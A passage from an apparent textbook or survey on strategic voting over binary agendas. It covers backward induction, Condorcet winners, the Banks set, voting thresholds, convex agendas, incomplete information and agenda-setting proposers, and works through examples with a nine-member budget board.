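Strategic voters work out a series of votes from the last one back to the first, which theorists call backward induction. Nothing follows the last vote, so there each member simply votes for the proposal they prefer. The board would choose L over H, and M over L. Members can therefore replace each possible second vote with its result:

```
Vote 1: H or M?
├── H wins → L
└── M wins → M
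```

The first vote, nominally between H and M, is in effect a choice between L and M. The five members who prefer M to L vote for M and the other four vote for H, so M wins 5 to 4, although six members prefer M to H. Anyone who read the minutes as a record of preferences would wrongly conclude that the four low-budget members prefer H to M.

With a longer agenda, the voters repeat the step. They replace each last vote with its winner, so the second-to-last votes become the last, and they continue until they reach the first vote.

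### The theorem for every binary agenda

Strategic voters adopt the Condorcet winner under any binary agenda that includes it. Miller (1977) established this in *Graph-Theoretical Approaches to the Theory of Voting*, and *Voting with Random Proposers* (2024) cites the result in the same general form. McKelvey and Niemi (1978) formalized the backward method in *A multistage game representation of sophisticated voting for binary procedures*.

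The proof follows the Condorcet winner, *c*, back through the tree. Since the agenda includes *c*, at least one branch ends in it. At the last vote on that branch, a majority prefers *c* to whatever is on the other side, so *c* wins. At the vote before that, one side leads to *c* and the other leads to some definite proposal. If that proposal is not *c*, a majority prefers *c* and votes for the side that leads to it. The same is true at each earlier vote, back to the first.

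The proof for truthful voters needed every vote to be between two single proposals. Here a vote can be between any two groups of proposals, because voters who look ahead know which single proposal each side leads to.

Strategic voting corrects the outcome of the successive procedure. When the board voted truthfully on M, then H, with L as the status quo, M failed by 2 to 7. Strategic voters see that if M fails, H will fail too and L will stay in force, so the first vote is effectively between M and L. M passes by 5 to 4, with the three high-budget members voting yes because they know H cannot pass.

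The change is larger in the earlier example, where three voters rejected bill c, then a, then b, and kept the status quo, q, though all of them preferred c to q. If they vote strategically, they work out that q would defeat both a and b by 2 to 1. Rejecting c would therefore mean keeping q, so all three vote for c.

The town council also adopts the plain park. The fence will fail whether or not the playground passes, so the vote on the playground is a choice between an unfenced playground and the plain park. Voter 2 prefers the plain park and so joins voter 3 in rejecting the playground.

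The proof applies only when a simple majority decides every vote. Under a supermajority rule, strategic voters can still reject the Condorcet winner. In the earlier example with status quo q and a final threshold of six votes, the Condorcet winner, x, beat y but then got only five votes against q. Strategic voters foresee that x will fail against q and y will pass. The six who prefer y to q, including three whose favourite is x, therefore vote for y in the first round, and y is then adopted over q.

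### What the theorem assumes

Besides the usual assumptions of an odd number of voters and no indifference, the theorem assumes that voters know which proposal would win each comparison that matters. They don't need to know each other's full rankings. On the budget board, members need to know only that L beats H and M beats L. If the agenda has more than two votes, members must also expect each other to look ahead.

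The analysis assumes that voters act separately, so it leaves out deals in which two voters trade votes. Such deals are fragile because each voter may do better by breaking the agreement after the other has kept it.

A further assumption rules out pointless votes. Suppose all nine members vote for H in both rounds. The board adopts H, although five members rank it last, and no member can change this alone because the other eight would outvote them. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. With three or more voters, any proposal on any binary agenda can win in such an equilibrium.

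To exclude these cases, the theorem assumes that nobody casts a *weakly dominated* vote, one that never does better than some other vote and sometimes does worse. In a final vote between H and L, voting for H never helps a member who prefers L, and it makes H win if the other eight are split evenly. If nobody casts such votes, the majority's choice wins every final vote, and the voters can apply the same test to the vote before it.

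Farquharson defined strategic voting through a similar process of elimination. Each voter starts with every possible plan for how to vote at each point in the tree and crosses out the weakly dominated plans. This may make other plans dominated, so the voters repeat the process until no dominated plans are left. According to Dhillon and Lockwood's *When are Plurality Rule Voting Games Dominance-Solvable?* (1999), Farquharson called the vote "determinate" if all the remaining plans lead to the same result.

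Barberà and Gerber show why elimination and backward induction give the same result for binary agendas. The first round removes every plan that includes choosing the less preferred proposal in a last vote. The result of each last vote is then known, so voters can rank the choices in the second-to-last votes by the results they lead to. The next round removes the plans that go against those rankings, and so on back to the first vote. This works for any voting threshold, provided a fixed rule settles ties.

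That argument assumes that members vote simultaneously at each step. In a roll call, they vote one after another and hear the earlier votes. Hummel (2005), in *Iterative Elimination of Weakly Dominated Strategies in Binary Voting Agendas*, proves that with two proposals, eliminating weakly dominated plans in any order leaves plans that produce only voting consistent with backward induction. With more than two proposals, some orders of elimination can fail to do this, and sometimes every order fails.

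### Majority cycles and the advantage of coming early

People have long known that the order of voting can change the result. According to Barberà and Gerber, Farquharson relied heavily on a letter Pliny the Younger wrote about this in A.D. 105. When voters are strategic, the order doesn't change the result if there is a Condorcet winner, but it can still change it if the majorities form a cycle.

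Backward induction still gives a single result in that case, and the result still belongs to the top cycle. The proof is the same as before, with the top cycle in place of *c*. Once a branch leads to a member of the top cycle, only another member can replace it as the induction works back to the first vote.

But strategic voting reverses the effect of the order. Consider again the three voters for whom x beats y, y beats z, and z beats x, now voting on y against z first, with the winner facing x. If they are truthful, y wins and then loses to x. If they are strategic, they see that y would lose to x in the second vote, while z would win. The first vote is therefore in effect between x and z, and z wins by 2 to 1, because voter 2, whose favourite is y, votes for z to avoid x. In any cycle of three, the proposal that sits out the first vote wins if voters are truthful, but loses to the proposal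 that beats it if they are strategic.

More generally, with strategic voters, a winning proposal still wins if it is moved earlier, under either the amendment or the successive procedure. The last proposal can win only if it is the Condorcet winner. Suppose that q comes last under the amendment procedure and some proposal beats it. Every final vote is between q and another proposal, so each branch leads to q or to a proposal that beats q, and at least one leads to a proposal that beats q. As voters reason back from the final votes to the first, the majority never chooses q over a proposal that beats it, so q loses.

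When the status quo is voted on last, as it usually is, truthful voters keep it if it beats the one version of the bill that reaches that vote, but strategic voters keep it only if it beats every version. Strategic voters can therefore replace it more easily than truthful voters can when there is a cycle.

Under the successive procedure, strategic voting gives the same result as truthful voting under the amendment procedure with the order reversed. Voters first work out which of the last two proposals would win, then compare that winner with the proposal before it, and continue to the front of the list. Any member of the top cycle can therefore win under some order, a result that Barberà and Gerber credit to Miller.

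Voters who look ahead can still adopt a proposal when all of them prefer another one. In the earlier example with four proposals, all three voters preferred z to v, but truthful voters adopted v when the order was z, y, x, v. Under the successive procedure, strategic voters adopt v if the order is v, x, y, z. They foresee that rejecting v would lead to x, because y would defeat z and x would defeat y. Voters 2 and 3 prefer v to x, so they accept v at the first vote.

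### The Banks set

Strategic voters cannot make this mistake under the amendment procedure. In *Sophisticated Voting Outcomes and Agenda Control*, Banks identified exactly which proposals they can adopt, a set now called the *Banks set*.

A proposal is in the Banks set if it can head a line of proposals in which each beats all those behind it and no proposal outside the line beats every member. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only member of the Banks set, because it beats every member of any line headed by another proposal.

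In the four-proposal example, x beats y, y beats z and v, z beats v and x, and v beats x. The line x, y passes the test because neither z nor v beats both of its members. The lines y, z, v and z, v, x also pass. The only lines v can head are v alone and v, x, and both fail because z beats v and x. The Banks set therefore contains x, y and z but not v.

No proposal in the Banks set is ranked below some other proposal by everyone. If everyone prefers z to v, then z beats v and every proposal that v beats, because the majority that prefers v to that proposal also prefers z to it. So z can always go at the front of a line headed by v.

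The Banks set can be much smaller than the top cycle. Suppose 17 proposals take v's place in each voter's ranking, and all three voters rank those 17 in the same order. Then all 20 proposals are in the top cycle, but the Banks set still contains only x, y and z.

A shortcut for finding the strategic result under the amendment procedure is to start a list with the last proposal and work towards the first, adding a proposal only if it beats everything already on the list. The last proposal added wins. For the order z, y, x, v, the list starts with v. We leave out x, which loses to v, add y, which beats v, and leave out z, which loses to y. Strategic voters therefore adopt y, whereas truthful voters adopted v.

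A full tree for ten proposals has 511 points where the group might have to vote, but the shortcut takes at most 45 comparisons. Even so, expecting members to work this out during a meeting may be unrealistic.

### Manipulating the order under different thresholds

A chair who chooses the order of voting can get any proposal in the top cycle adopted under the successive procedure, but only those in the Banks set under the amendment procedure. Barberà and Gerber extend this comparison to every voting threshold, including those below half. In their model, a proposal needs a fixed number of votes to defeat one later in the order. If it falls short, the later one wins.

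They prove that the order makes no difference, under either procedure, exactly when one proposal reaches the threshold against every rival and no rival reaches it against that proposal. On the budget board, M meets this condition only if the threshold is five:

- With a threshold of six, M's five votes against L are not enough. If L comes last, it wins, and if M comes last, M wins.
- With a threshold of four, M has enough votes against L, but L also has enough against M. Whichever of the two comes first in the order wins.

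A higher threshold makes it harder for a proposal to defeat every rival, while a lower one makes it easier for some rival to defeat the proposal. Simple majority best balances these effects, so it protects the widest range of preferences from manipulation.

When simple majority doesn't prevent manipulation, another threshold may limit the chair more. Barberà and Gerber give an example with five voters:

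| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | z | y | x |
| 2 | y | x | z |
| 1 | x | z | y |

Here y beats x by 4 to 1, x beats z by 3 to 2, and z beats y by 3 to 2. With a threshold of three, the chair can get any of the three proposals adopted under either procedure. With a threshold of four, the chair can get only y or z adopted. One proposal then needs four votes to defeat another, and only y has that many, against x. So x can neither defeat a later proposal nor survive if it comes last.

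Raising the threshold to five again lets the chair get any of the three proposals adopted, because whichever comes last wins. Under the amendment procedure, unanimity always gives the chair the most freedom. The chair can then get any proposal adopted unless there is another that everyone prefers to it.

The successive procedure gives the chair at least as much choice as the amendment procedure at every threshold, and sometimes more. It can also select a proposal that everyone ranks below another, at any threshold short of unanimity. The amendment procedure never does this. Barberà and Gerber conclude that a group worried about manipulation has a reason to prefer the amendment procedure. That conclusion also holds if the earlier proposal wins when neither side has enough votes, although the successive procedure can then select a proposal that everyone ranks below another even when the threshold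 is unanimity.

### A single vote for all the proposals

Strategic voters are much harder to predict when they choose among all the proposals at once. Suppose each board member has one vote, and the budget with the most votes wins. If the members expect a close race between L and M, the three members whose favourite is H vote for M, which wins by 5 to 4. If they expect a close race between L and H, one of the two members whose favourite is M votes for L and the other votes for H, so L wins by 5 to 4. In both cases, nobody can get a better result by changing only their own vote, and nobody votes for their last choice.

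The board can therefore reject the Condorcet winner simply because its members expect it to lose. Dhillon and Lockwood show that with more than three voters, the only weakly dominated vote under this rule is a vote for one's last choice. Even if no one votes that way, any proposal can still win unless it loses to every rival, as H does on the budget board.

Repeated elimination sometimes leaves a single result. Dhillon and Lockwood prove that with three proposals, this happens if more than two-thirds of the voters agree on which proposal is worst. None of those voters will vote for it, so it gets less than a third of the votes and cannot win. Everyone can then ignore it and choose between the other two. On the budget board, only five of the nine members rank H last, and the elimination stops after one round.

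Even when elimination produces a single result in a small group, that result may not be the Condorcet winner. Dhillon and Lockwood show, by adding copies of the same voters, that a single result is always the Condorcet winner if the electorate is large enough.

### Eliminating the weakest proposal

A group can avoid this problem without voting on pairs by holding several rounds and dropping the proposal with the fewest votes each time. If the board members vote truthfully, they drop M in the first round, because L gets 4 votes, H gets 3 and M gets 2.

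Strategic voters look ahead to the last round. If M drops out in the first round, L beats H in the last. If L or H drops out, M wins. The first round is therefore a choice between L and M, and the five members who prefer M to L vote for M. With five of the nine votes, M can't come last, so it reaches the last round and wins.

Bag, Sabourian and Winter (2005), in *Sequential Elimination vs. Instantaneous Voting*, prove that strategic voters who know each other's preferences adopt the Condorcet winner under any procedure that eliminates one proposal per round, provided two conditions hold. A majority must always be able to save a proposal of its choice from elimination, and voters must base their votes on which proposals remain, not on how earlier votes were split. If there is no Condorcet winner, the adopted proposal still belongs to the top cycle.

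Small changes to the rules can break the guarantee. Bag and colleagues show that strategic voters can fail to adopt the Condorcet winner if the first round eliminates all but two proposals, or if a proposal wins outright as soon as it gets a majority. The same can happen if voters submit their rankings only once, at the start, and the count then eliminates the weakest proposals in turn.

Most familiar single-round rules do not guarantee that the Condorcet winner is adopted, but the same rules do if the group votes again after each elimination. The published version of *Multi-stage voting, sequential elimination and Condorcet consistency*, by Bag, Sabourian and Winter, makes an exception for negative voting, in which people vote against a proposal. *Selecting the Condorcet Winner* reaches a similar conclusion about single-round rules such as plurality and approval voting, and proposes two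 other multi-stage rules that select the Condorcet winner under mild conditions.

The International Olympic Committee chose the host of the 2012 Games by eliminating the city with the fewest votes in each round. Moscow, New York, Madrid and Paris dropped out in that order, and London won. Madrid's total fell from 32 votes in the second round to 31 in the third, even though New York had been eliminated. Truthful voters with fixed preferences would not stop voting for a city that was still in the running. The press concluded that some members had changed their minds, but Bag and colleagues point out that strategic voters with fixed preferences could have produced the same totals.

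## Voters who do not know each other's preferences

Strategic voters adopt the Condorcet winner if they know which proposal would win each later vote. Voters who know only their own rankings have to guess, and a reasonable guess can lead them to reject the Condorcet winner.

Suppose the budget board votes first on H against M and then on the winner against L. A member who ranks the budgets L, M, H thinks that M has an 80 percent chance of beating L in the second vote and H a 40 percent chance. The member values L at 1, M at *v* and H at 0. If H wins the first vote, the member's expected value is 0.6, because L then has a 60 percent chance of winning. If M wins the first vote, the expected value is 0.2 + 0.8*v*. Voting for H is therefore better if *v* is less than 0.5. The strength of members' preferences now affects how they vote, although it made no difference when they knew each other's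 rankings.

*The Welfare Consequences of Strategic Voting in Two Commonly Used Parliamentary Agendas* (Lehtinen 2007) uses this kind of calculation, which comes from a 1981 model by Enelow. In one example, two voters value y at 1, x at 0.9 and z at 0, while a third values x at 1, z at 0.9 and y at 0. The Condorcet winner is y, which beats each rival 2 to 1. All three voters believe that x would beat z with probability 0.9 and y would beat z with probability 0.7. When x meets y in the first vote, with the winner to face z, the first two voters expect 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 if x advances and 0.7 if y does, so they vote for x. The third voter does too, and y loses 3 to 0. Lehtinen regards this as an improvement, because x is worth a total of 2.8 to the three voters and y only 2.

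### What a decisive vote implies about the others

A vote changes the result only if the other voters are evenly split. A strategic voter can therefore assume an even split, infer the others' preferences from it, and vote accordingly. Ordeshook and Palfrey (1988) analysed agendas this way in *Agendas, Strategic Voting, and Signaling with Incomplete Information*. They looked for a Bayesian equilibrium, in which each voter's plan is the best on average, given the others' plans and the chances of each ranking. Each voter in their model has one of three rankings, x-y-z, y-z-x or z-x-y, which together can produce a majority cycle.

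Ordeshook and Palfrey found that the Condorcet winner can lose even if nearly everyone on the committee likes it best. Suppose a committee of 101 votes on x against y and then on the winner against z. Each member independently has a 90 percent chance of ranking the proposals x-y-z and a 5 percent chance of each of two other rankings. About 91 members will rank x first, yet in one equilibrium all of them vote for y over x in the first vote.

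In that equilibrium, only members with the ranking z-x-y vote for x. A member who ranks x first is decisive only if 50 of the other 100 vote for x, and those 50 will vote for z in the second vote. To beat z, x would need the votes of all the remaining 50. Each of them either ranks x first or has the ranking y-z-x, so the chance that they all rank x first is (0.90/0.95)⁵⁰, or about 7 percent. All 50 prefer y to z, so y would certainly beat z. If z is worth nothing to the member, voting for y is better as long as y is worth more than 7 percent as much as x. Everyone who ranks x first reasons the same way and votes for y, so x loses the first vote by about 96 to 5.

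The same committee has another equilibrium in which nearly all these members vote for x and x wins. Lehtinen also finds the model's assumptions implausible. Its voters are sure that nobody holds three of the six possible rankings, and they base their beliefs on the assumption that their own vote is decisive. Lehtinen accepts that voters should compare what each choice would lead to, but considers it irrational for them to revise their beliefs about the others in this way. The objection is strong for the committee of 101, whose members expect about five votes for x but reason as if there were 50. A member who relied on the 90 percent figure would expect x to beat z and would vote for x.

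On a small committee, however, even splits are common, and the Condorcet winner can lose without any unusual restriction on rankings. *Content-Based Agendas and Qualified Majorities in Sequential Voting* (Kleiner and Moldovanu, 2017) gives an example with three voters who have single-peaked preferences. Suppose they vote on H against M and then on the winner against L, and each voter is equally likely to have any of the four single-peaked rankings. In equilibrium, voters who like L best vote for H in the first round if M is worth at most half as much to them as L (with H worth nothing), and everyone else votes truthfully.

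A member who likes L best decides the first vote half the time, when one colleague votes for H and the other for M. If this member votes for H, L wins the second vote with probability 3/4. If the member votes for M, L wins with probability 1/2 and M wins otherwise. When the three members have three different favourites, M is the Condorcet winner but loses the first vote by 2 to 1, because the member who likes L best votes strategically for H. If the member who likes M best prefers H to L, H then wins the second vote, and the strategic voter gets their last choice.

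When strategic voters know each other's preferences, any proposal that can win under a longer amendment agenda can also win under one with only two votes. Ordeshook and Palfrey also show that this need not be true when preferences are private.

They also show that a non-binding straw poll can change the result. Voters who already know each other's preferences learn nothing from a poll. On the committee of 101, honest answers would show that most members rank x first and that voting for x is safe.

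Binding votes can also reveal information, so members may vote to mislead the others. Lehtinen's analysis implies that they have no reason to do this with three proposals, because the second vote is the last and everyone votes truthfully in it whatever they have learned. With four or more proposals, information from the first vote can affect how members vote in the second.

### Agendas without gaps

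Members of a board can avoid this guesswork if it votes in a suitable order. Kleiner and Moldovanu show that when preferences are single-peaked, a *convex agenda* makes truthful voting an equilibrium whatever rankings the voters have. An agenda is convex if each side of every vote leads to an unbroken stretch of the line of proposals. Only one of the budget board's three possible orders under the amendment procedure meets this condition:

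| First vote | Possible results on each side | Convex? |
|---|---|---|
| H or M | H or L; M or L | No, the first side skips M |
| L or M | L or H; M or H | No, the first side skips M |
| L or H | L or M; M or H | Yes |

If the board votes on L against H first, M is certain to be in the second vote. The four low-budget members can no longer keep M out by voting for H. They would only change the second vote from L against M to H against M, which is worse for them. The three high-budget members have no reason to vote for L either.

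The two members who like M best may be less sure, because M could win the second round whether it faces L or H. For the one who prefers L to H, a vote for L is decisive only if four of the other eight members vote for H. Anyone with single-peaked preferences who prefers H to L also prefers M to L, so those four will vote for M in the second round. With this member's own vote, M has five votes and wins. The member can therefore vote truthfully without knowing how likely any ranking is, because a decisive vote for L leads to M.

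### The proof for convex agendas

The proof is simplest when the two sides of each vote have no proposal in common, as in the successive procedure. Suppose a simple majority decides every vote, a voter's favourite among the remaining proposals is on the left side, and all the other voters vote truthfully. Let *k* be the rightmost proposal on that side.

1. The voter prefers *k* to everything on the right side, because *k* is either the voter's favourite or lies between that favourite and the right side.
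2. The voter is decisive only if the others are evenly split. Half of them then have their favourites on the right side, beyond *k*.
3. If the left side wins, *k* becomes the rightmost proposal remaining, so that half now like *k* best. At every later vote, they choose the side that contains *k*. If the voter does the same, they have a majority, and *k* wins.

Voting left can get the voter at least *k*, which is better than anything voting right could lead to. The same argument applies at every vote, with left and right exchanged where necessary, so nobody gains by voting untruthfully. Kleiner and Moldovanu call the result an ex-post perfect equilibrium. Even if voters learned everyone's preferences afterwards, none would wish they had voted differently.

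Truthful voters then adopt the Condorcet winner. With single-peaked preferences, this is the median voter's favourite. If this proposal is on the left side of a vote, the median voter and everyone whose favourite lies further left vote for that side, and they are a majority. The same argument applies on the right. The side containing the Condorcet winner therefore wins every vote, until only that proposal remains.

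In the amendment procedure, the two sides of a vote can have proposals in common, so Kleiner and Moldovanu need a longer proof. They also show that no group of voters, such as a party, can gain by coordinating its votes. To keep the agenda convex, the chair must pair the two most extreme proposals that remain at each vote. With four proposals on a line, proposal 1 meets proposal 4 first. If 1 wins, it meets 3, and if 4 wins, it meets 2. A fixed list can't do this with more than three proposals.

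The usual practice of voting on the status quo last also makes the agenda non-convex if the status quo is at one end of the line, as L is on the budget board.

The result depends on the other members voting truthfully, as well as on the order of voting. If they do, truthful voting is a member's best choice whatever the others' single-peaked rankings are. Suppose three members vote on L, then M, then H under the successive procedure, and the first member ranks the budgets M, L, H. The second accepts L but then rejects M, and the third rejects both. If the first member votes truthfully, the group adopts H. If the first member accepts L instead, the group adopts L, which that member prefers to H. A truthful member with a single-peaked ranking would never vote as the second member does, but a confused or malicious one might.

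A chair must also know where each proposal lies on the line. Kleiner and Moldovanu acknowledge that people may disagree about a proposal's content, which gives the chair some room for manipulation that a fixed procedural order would prevent. Their later paper, *Voting Agendas and Preferences on Trees*, extends the approach to proposals that fit on a branching tree but not on one line. Each vote divides the remaining tree into two smaller ones, and strategic voters again vote truthfully.

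### From one end of the line to the other

A successive agenda is convex if the group always votes next on one of the two most extreme proposals remaining. The group can start at either end and work across, or switch between the ends. With ten proposals, 512 of the 3.6 million possible orders are convex.

Suppose a board of nine is choosing between budgets of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. Two members like 10 best, one likes 20, two like 30, two like 40 and two like 50. The median voter's favourite is 30.

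| Vote | Starting from the lowest budget | Starting from the highest budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 fails, 2–7 | 50 fails, 2–7 |
| 2 | 20 fails, 3–6 | 40 fails, 4–5 |
| 3 | 30 passes, 5–4 | 30 passes, 6–3 |

As the board considers successively higher budgets, starting at 10, members whose favourites have already failed vote for the next budget because it is the closest one left. The number of yes votes therefore grows until the median voter also votes yes.

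A member who likes 30 best need not accept 20 for fear of ending up with 50. The member's vote on 20 is decisive only if four others accept it. If 20 then fails, those four will all accept 30, and the member's vote will give it a majority.

The original board voted on M, then H, with L as the status quo. This order had no such safeguard, because rejecting M left only L and H, with a gap between them.

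### Qualified majorities and pessimistic voters

A convex agenda is not enough if some votes require more than a simple majority, so Kleiner and Moldovanu add a second condition, monotonicity. When the two sides of each vote share no proposals, monotonicity requires the following of any two votes. If one divides the line further to the left than the other, its left side must need at least as many votes as the other's left side. The same holds for right sides when a vote divides the line further to the right. More extreme proposals are then at least as hard to adopt as moderate ones. A constant threshold satisfies the condition.

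Suppose the original board of nine votes on L, then M, with H adopted if both fail:

| Votes needed for L | Votes needed for M | Result of truthful voting | Is truthful voting an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | L gets 4 and M gets 6, so H wins | No |
| 7 | 5 | L gets 4 and M gets 6, so M wins | Yes |
| 7 | 7 | L gets 4 and M gets 6, so H wins | Yes |

With the first pair of thresholds, the member who ranks the budgets M, L, H would have done better to accept L, which would then have passed with five votes. The second pair removes this problem, because that member's vote on L is decisive only if six others accept it, and those six will all accept M if L fails. In the third case, truthful voting is still an equilibrium, but the board adopts H, which five of its nine members rank last, instead of the Condorcet winner.

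Some rules treat voters equally, adopt any proposal that everyone likes best, and give nobody with single-peaked preferences a reason to misstate them. Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that every such rule works as if it added a fixed set of "phantom" voters and then chose the median favourite. A board of nine has eight phantoms, and the voting thresholds determine which proposals they like best. Under simple majority, four like L best and four like H best, so they cancel out. If L and M each need seven votes, two phantoms like L best and six like H best, which moves the median to H. Kleiner and Moldovanu prove that a group can reproduce any of these rules with any convex agenda by choosing suitable thresholds.

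Truthful voting in these results means Farquharson's version, which *Sequential pairwise voting* (Osborne 2025) calls optimistic. Optimistic voters compare the best outcome on each side of a vote, while pessimists would compare the worst. In Osborne's counterexample, two voters rank the budgets M, H, L and the third ranks them L, M, H. They vote on H first and, if it fails, choose between L and M.

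The first two voters are pessimists who fear ending up with L, so they accept H, which passes by 2 to 1. But both prefer M, and if either had rejected H, the two would have adopted M in the second vote. Pessimistic voting is therefore not an equilibrium, even though the agenda is convex and the preferences are single-peaked.

### Judgements that depend on other people's information

In the models so far, members know what they want and care about others' preferences only because these affect the result. But members may also change their minds when they learn what others know. On a central bank's committee, for example, each regional banker may have information about one region that affects which interest rate is best for all of them. *Voting with interdependent values* (Gershkov, Kleiner and colleagues, 2023) studies this kind of choice.

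Each member receives a private signal, −1 for low or +1 for high. A member's ideal point on the line is

*γ* × own signal + (1 − *γ*) × average of the others' signals.

With *n* members, the weight *γ* runs from 1/*n* to 1. When *γ* is 1, members care only about their own signals. When it is 1/*n*, they would all want the same thing if they knew all the signals. Members prefer proposals closer to their ideal point, so if all the signals were public, the Condorcet winner would be the proposal closest to the ideal point of the members with the more common signal.

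Take nine members with *γ* = 0.3, and place L at −1, M at 0 and H at 1:

| Low signals | High signals | Ideal point of members with low signals | Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | −0.30 | M |
| 6 | 3 | −0.475 | M |
| 7 | 2 | −0.65 | L |
| 8 | 1 | −0.825 | L |
| 9 | 0 | −1 | L |

The board can find the right proposal by voting on L against H, announcing the count, and then putting the winner against M. Members follow their signals in the first vote, so everyone learns from the count how many members have each signal. After a 6–3 vote for L, all nine members prefer M, and M wins the second vote 9–0. After a 7–2 vote for L, the seven members with low signals still prefer L, which wins again.

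Gershkov and colleagues prove that this is an equilibrium for any number of proposals if the board keeps pairing the two most extreme ones. Members with the more common signal get the proposal they like best. Those with the other signal can only make things worse for themselves by misreporting, because doing so moves the majority's ideal point further from their own. The proof assumes that members with the same signal give it the same weight, and the result can fail if they don't.

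With private preferences, every convex agenda led to the same result, whether or not the chair announced the count. Here the procedure and the announcement both matter, unless *γ* is high enough:

- If the chair announces only that L won the first vote, members can't tell 6–3 from 7–2, so they don't know whether L or M is the Condorcet winner.
- If L meets M first, members with low signals should vote for L when there are seven of them but for M when there are six, and they don't yet know which is the case.
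- If the board uses the successive procedure and votes on L first, it has the same problem, even though the agenda is convex. Accepting L ends the voting before anyone can use the count.

A preliminary vote on whether to start with L or H could solve the successive procedure's problem, because members can reveal their signals through that vote. An equilibrium then exists in which they adopt the Condorcet winner.

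The positive result no longer holds if signals can vary in strength. Gershkov and colleagues let each signal take any value between −1 and 1 and find that no procedure can always select the Condorcet winner in an ex-post equilibrium, except when *γ* is exactly 1 or 1/*n*. Suppose the median member's ideal point is just to the left of the midpoint between two proposals, while another member's is just to the right. The second member can exaggerate their signal, which would be impossible with only two possible signals, and so pull the median member's ideal point across the midpoint and change the winner.

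Requiring only that members do best on average by being truthful doesn't help. Gershkov and colleagues prove this when members' signals are drawn independently from the same distribution, proposals form a continuous range, and a member's loss grows with the square of the proposal's distance from their ideal point.

They therefore propose a different definition of a Condorcet winner for members who can't see each other's signals. It is the proposal that would win a separate majority vote against each rival if members knew only their own signals and took into account what being decisive implied. Under the same assumptions, there is always exactly one. If *s* is the median signal, it lies at

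*γs* + (1 − *γ*)/2 × [average signal below *s* + average signal above *s*].

The revised definition uses the averages members would expect from the distribution of signals, rather than the average of the signals their colleagues actually received. Suppose signals are equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, *γ* is 0.5 and the median signal is 0.4. Signals below 0.4 average −0.3 and those above it average 0.7, so the revised Condorcet winner is at 0.3. If the other members' actual signals average −0.1, the original definition puts the winner at 0.15.

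A group can adopt the revised winner by asking everyone to name an ideal point and choosing the median. Sequential votes don't always select it, because strategic members learn from each result and change their minds. If members ignore both what earlier votes revealed and what later votes might bring, the amendment procedure selects it regardless of the order in which proposals are considered, but the successive procedure can still fail to.

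## Models in which participants choose what to propose

The results so far take the list of proposals as given. But a proposal can win only if someone puts it to a vote, and the people entitled to do that may prefer a different one.

Suppose the budget board has H in force, and only one member, who likes L best, may make a proposal. That member proposes L, which beats H by 5 to 4. The board never votes on M, the Condorcet winner.

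### The power of a single proposer

With one proposal and one vote, truthful and strategic voters behave in the same way, so the proposer can work out in advance what will pass. The result depends on the proposer's favourite and on the budget already in force:

| Budget in force | Proposer likes L best | Proposer likes M best | Proposer likes H best |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | L | M | M |
| M | M | M | M |
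| H | L | M | H |

Once M is in force, no proposer can remove it. If L is in force, even a proposer who likes H best offers M, because H would lose to L. The board fails to adopt M when the proposer is happy with the status quo and offers nothing better, or when the status quo is so unpopular that L can replace it too.

Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal analysed take-it-or-leave-it offers in 1978. Bernheim, Rangel and Rayo (2002) note in *Democratic Policy Making with Real-Time Agenda Setting* that the proposer in such a model does better when a majority likes the status quo less. Suppose budgets can take any value from 0 to 100, each member prefers whichever budget is closer to their favourite, and the median voter's favourite is 50, which makes 50 the Condorcet winner whatever the status quo. If the status quo is 30, a majority accepts anything up to 70 (counting a tie as acceptance), so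 a proposer who wants 100 proposes 70. If the status quo is 10, the same proposer can get 90.

Letting the same person make further proposals doesn't get M adopted. With H in force, the member who likes L best proposes L and then has no reason to propose anything else. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, Ali, Bernheim, Bloedel and Console Battilana (2023) study one person who makes every proposal and can adapt each one to the votes so far. They show that this person can get their favourite policy from any starting point, even when voters look ahead, if every other policy loses to one that the proposer likes better. A Condorcet winner that isn't the proposer's favourite violates this condition because it loses to nothing. It therefore limits the proposer's power, but only if it is already in force or somebody else can propose it.

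### How long "eventually" takes

Now suppose nobody controls the proposals. In each round, the group draws one of ten proposals at random and votes on it against the current winner. If voters are truthful, the Condorcet winner wins as soon as it comes up and then stays. The chance that it has come up within *T* rounds is 1 − 0.9^*T*:

| Rounds | Chance that the Condorcet winner has won |
|---|---|
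| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 22 | 90% |
| 44 | 99% |

The average wait is ten rounds. The group "eventually" adopts the Condorcet winner in the sense that the chance it has done so approaches 1 as the rounds continue, but no fixed number of rounds makes adoption certain. If the group never draws the same proposal twice, ten draws are enough, and the procedure is the amendment procedure in a random order.

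The wait grows with the number of proposals, and with a hundred, the group needs 230 rounds for a 90 percent chance of adopting the Condorcet winner. If budgets can take any value from 0 to 100 and the Condorcet winner is 50, a random draw will almost never be exactly 50, but it has a 10 percent chance of landing between 45 and 55. For such budgets, the table gives the chance of getting within five units of the Condorcet winner.

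People do not propose at random, however. If the budget board picks a member at random in each round and that member always proposes their own favourite, M has a 2 in 9 chance of coming up each time. The board has about a 92 percent chance of reaching it within ten rounds. But in this version of Miller's example, the Condorcet winner, c, is nobody's favourite:

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Fourth choice |
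|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | c | y | z |
| 2 | y | c | z | x |
| 3 | z | c | x | y |

If these voters propose only their favourites, c is never proposed, however many rounds they hold. z replaces x, y replaces z, x replaces y, and the cycle repeats. The group can reach c only if somebody sees a reason to propose a second choice.

### Random proposers who look ahead

Hans Gersbach and Kremena Valkanova describe a procedure that gives people such a reason in *Voting with Random Proposers*. The possible policies lie on a line from 0 to 1, and there are so many voters that no individual affects the totals. Each voter has a favourite point, and their loss is the squared distance between that point and the final policy. Everyone knows how the favourites are distributed, so they know the median favourite, *m*, which is the Condorcet winner.

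The group fixes the number of rounds, *T*, in advance, and *T* is at least two. In each round, a randomly chosen member may propose any point on the line. The group then votes between that proposal and the winner of the previous round, or the initial status quo in round 1. The new proposal wins ties. Only the winner of the last round takes effect.

The last proposer makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the current winner is *q* and the median is *m*, a majority accepts any point between *q* and 2*m* − *q*, its mirror image on the other side of the median (or the end of the line, if that comes first). For example, if *m* is 0.5 and *q* is 0.3, a last proposer whose favourite is 0.6 gets 0.6. One whose favourite is 0.9 proposes 0.7, the highest point that will pass, and one whose favourite is 0.1 can't improve on 0.3.

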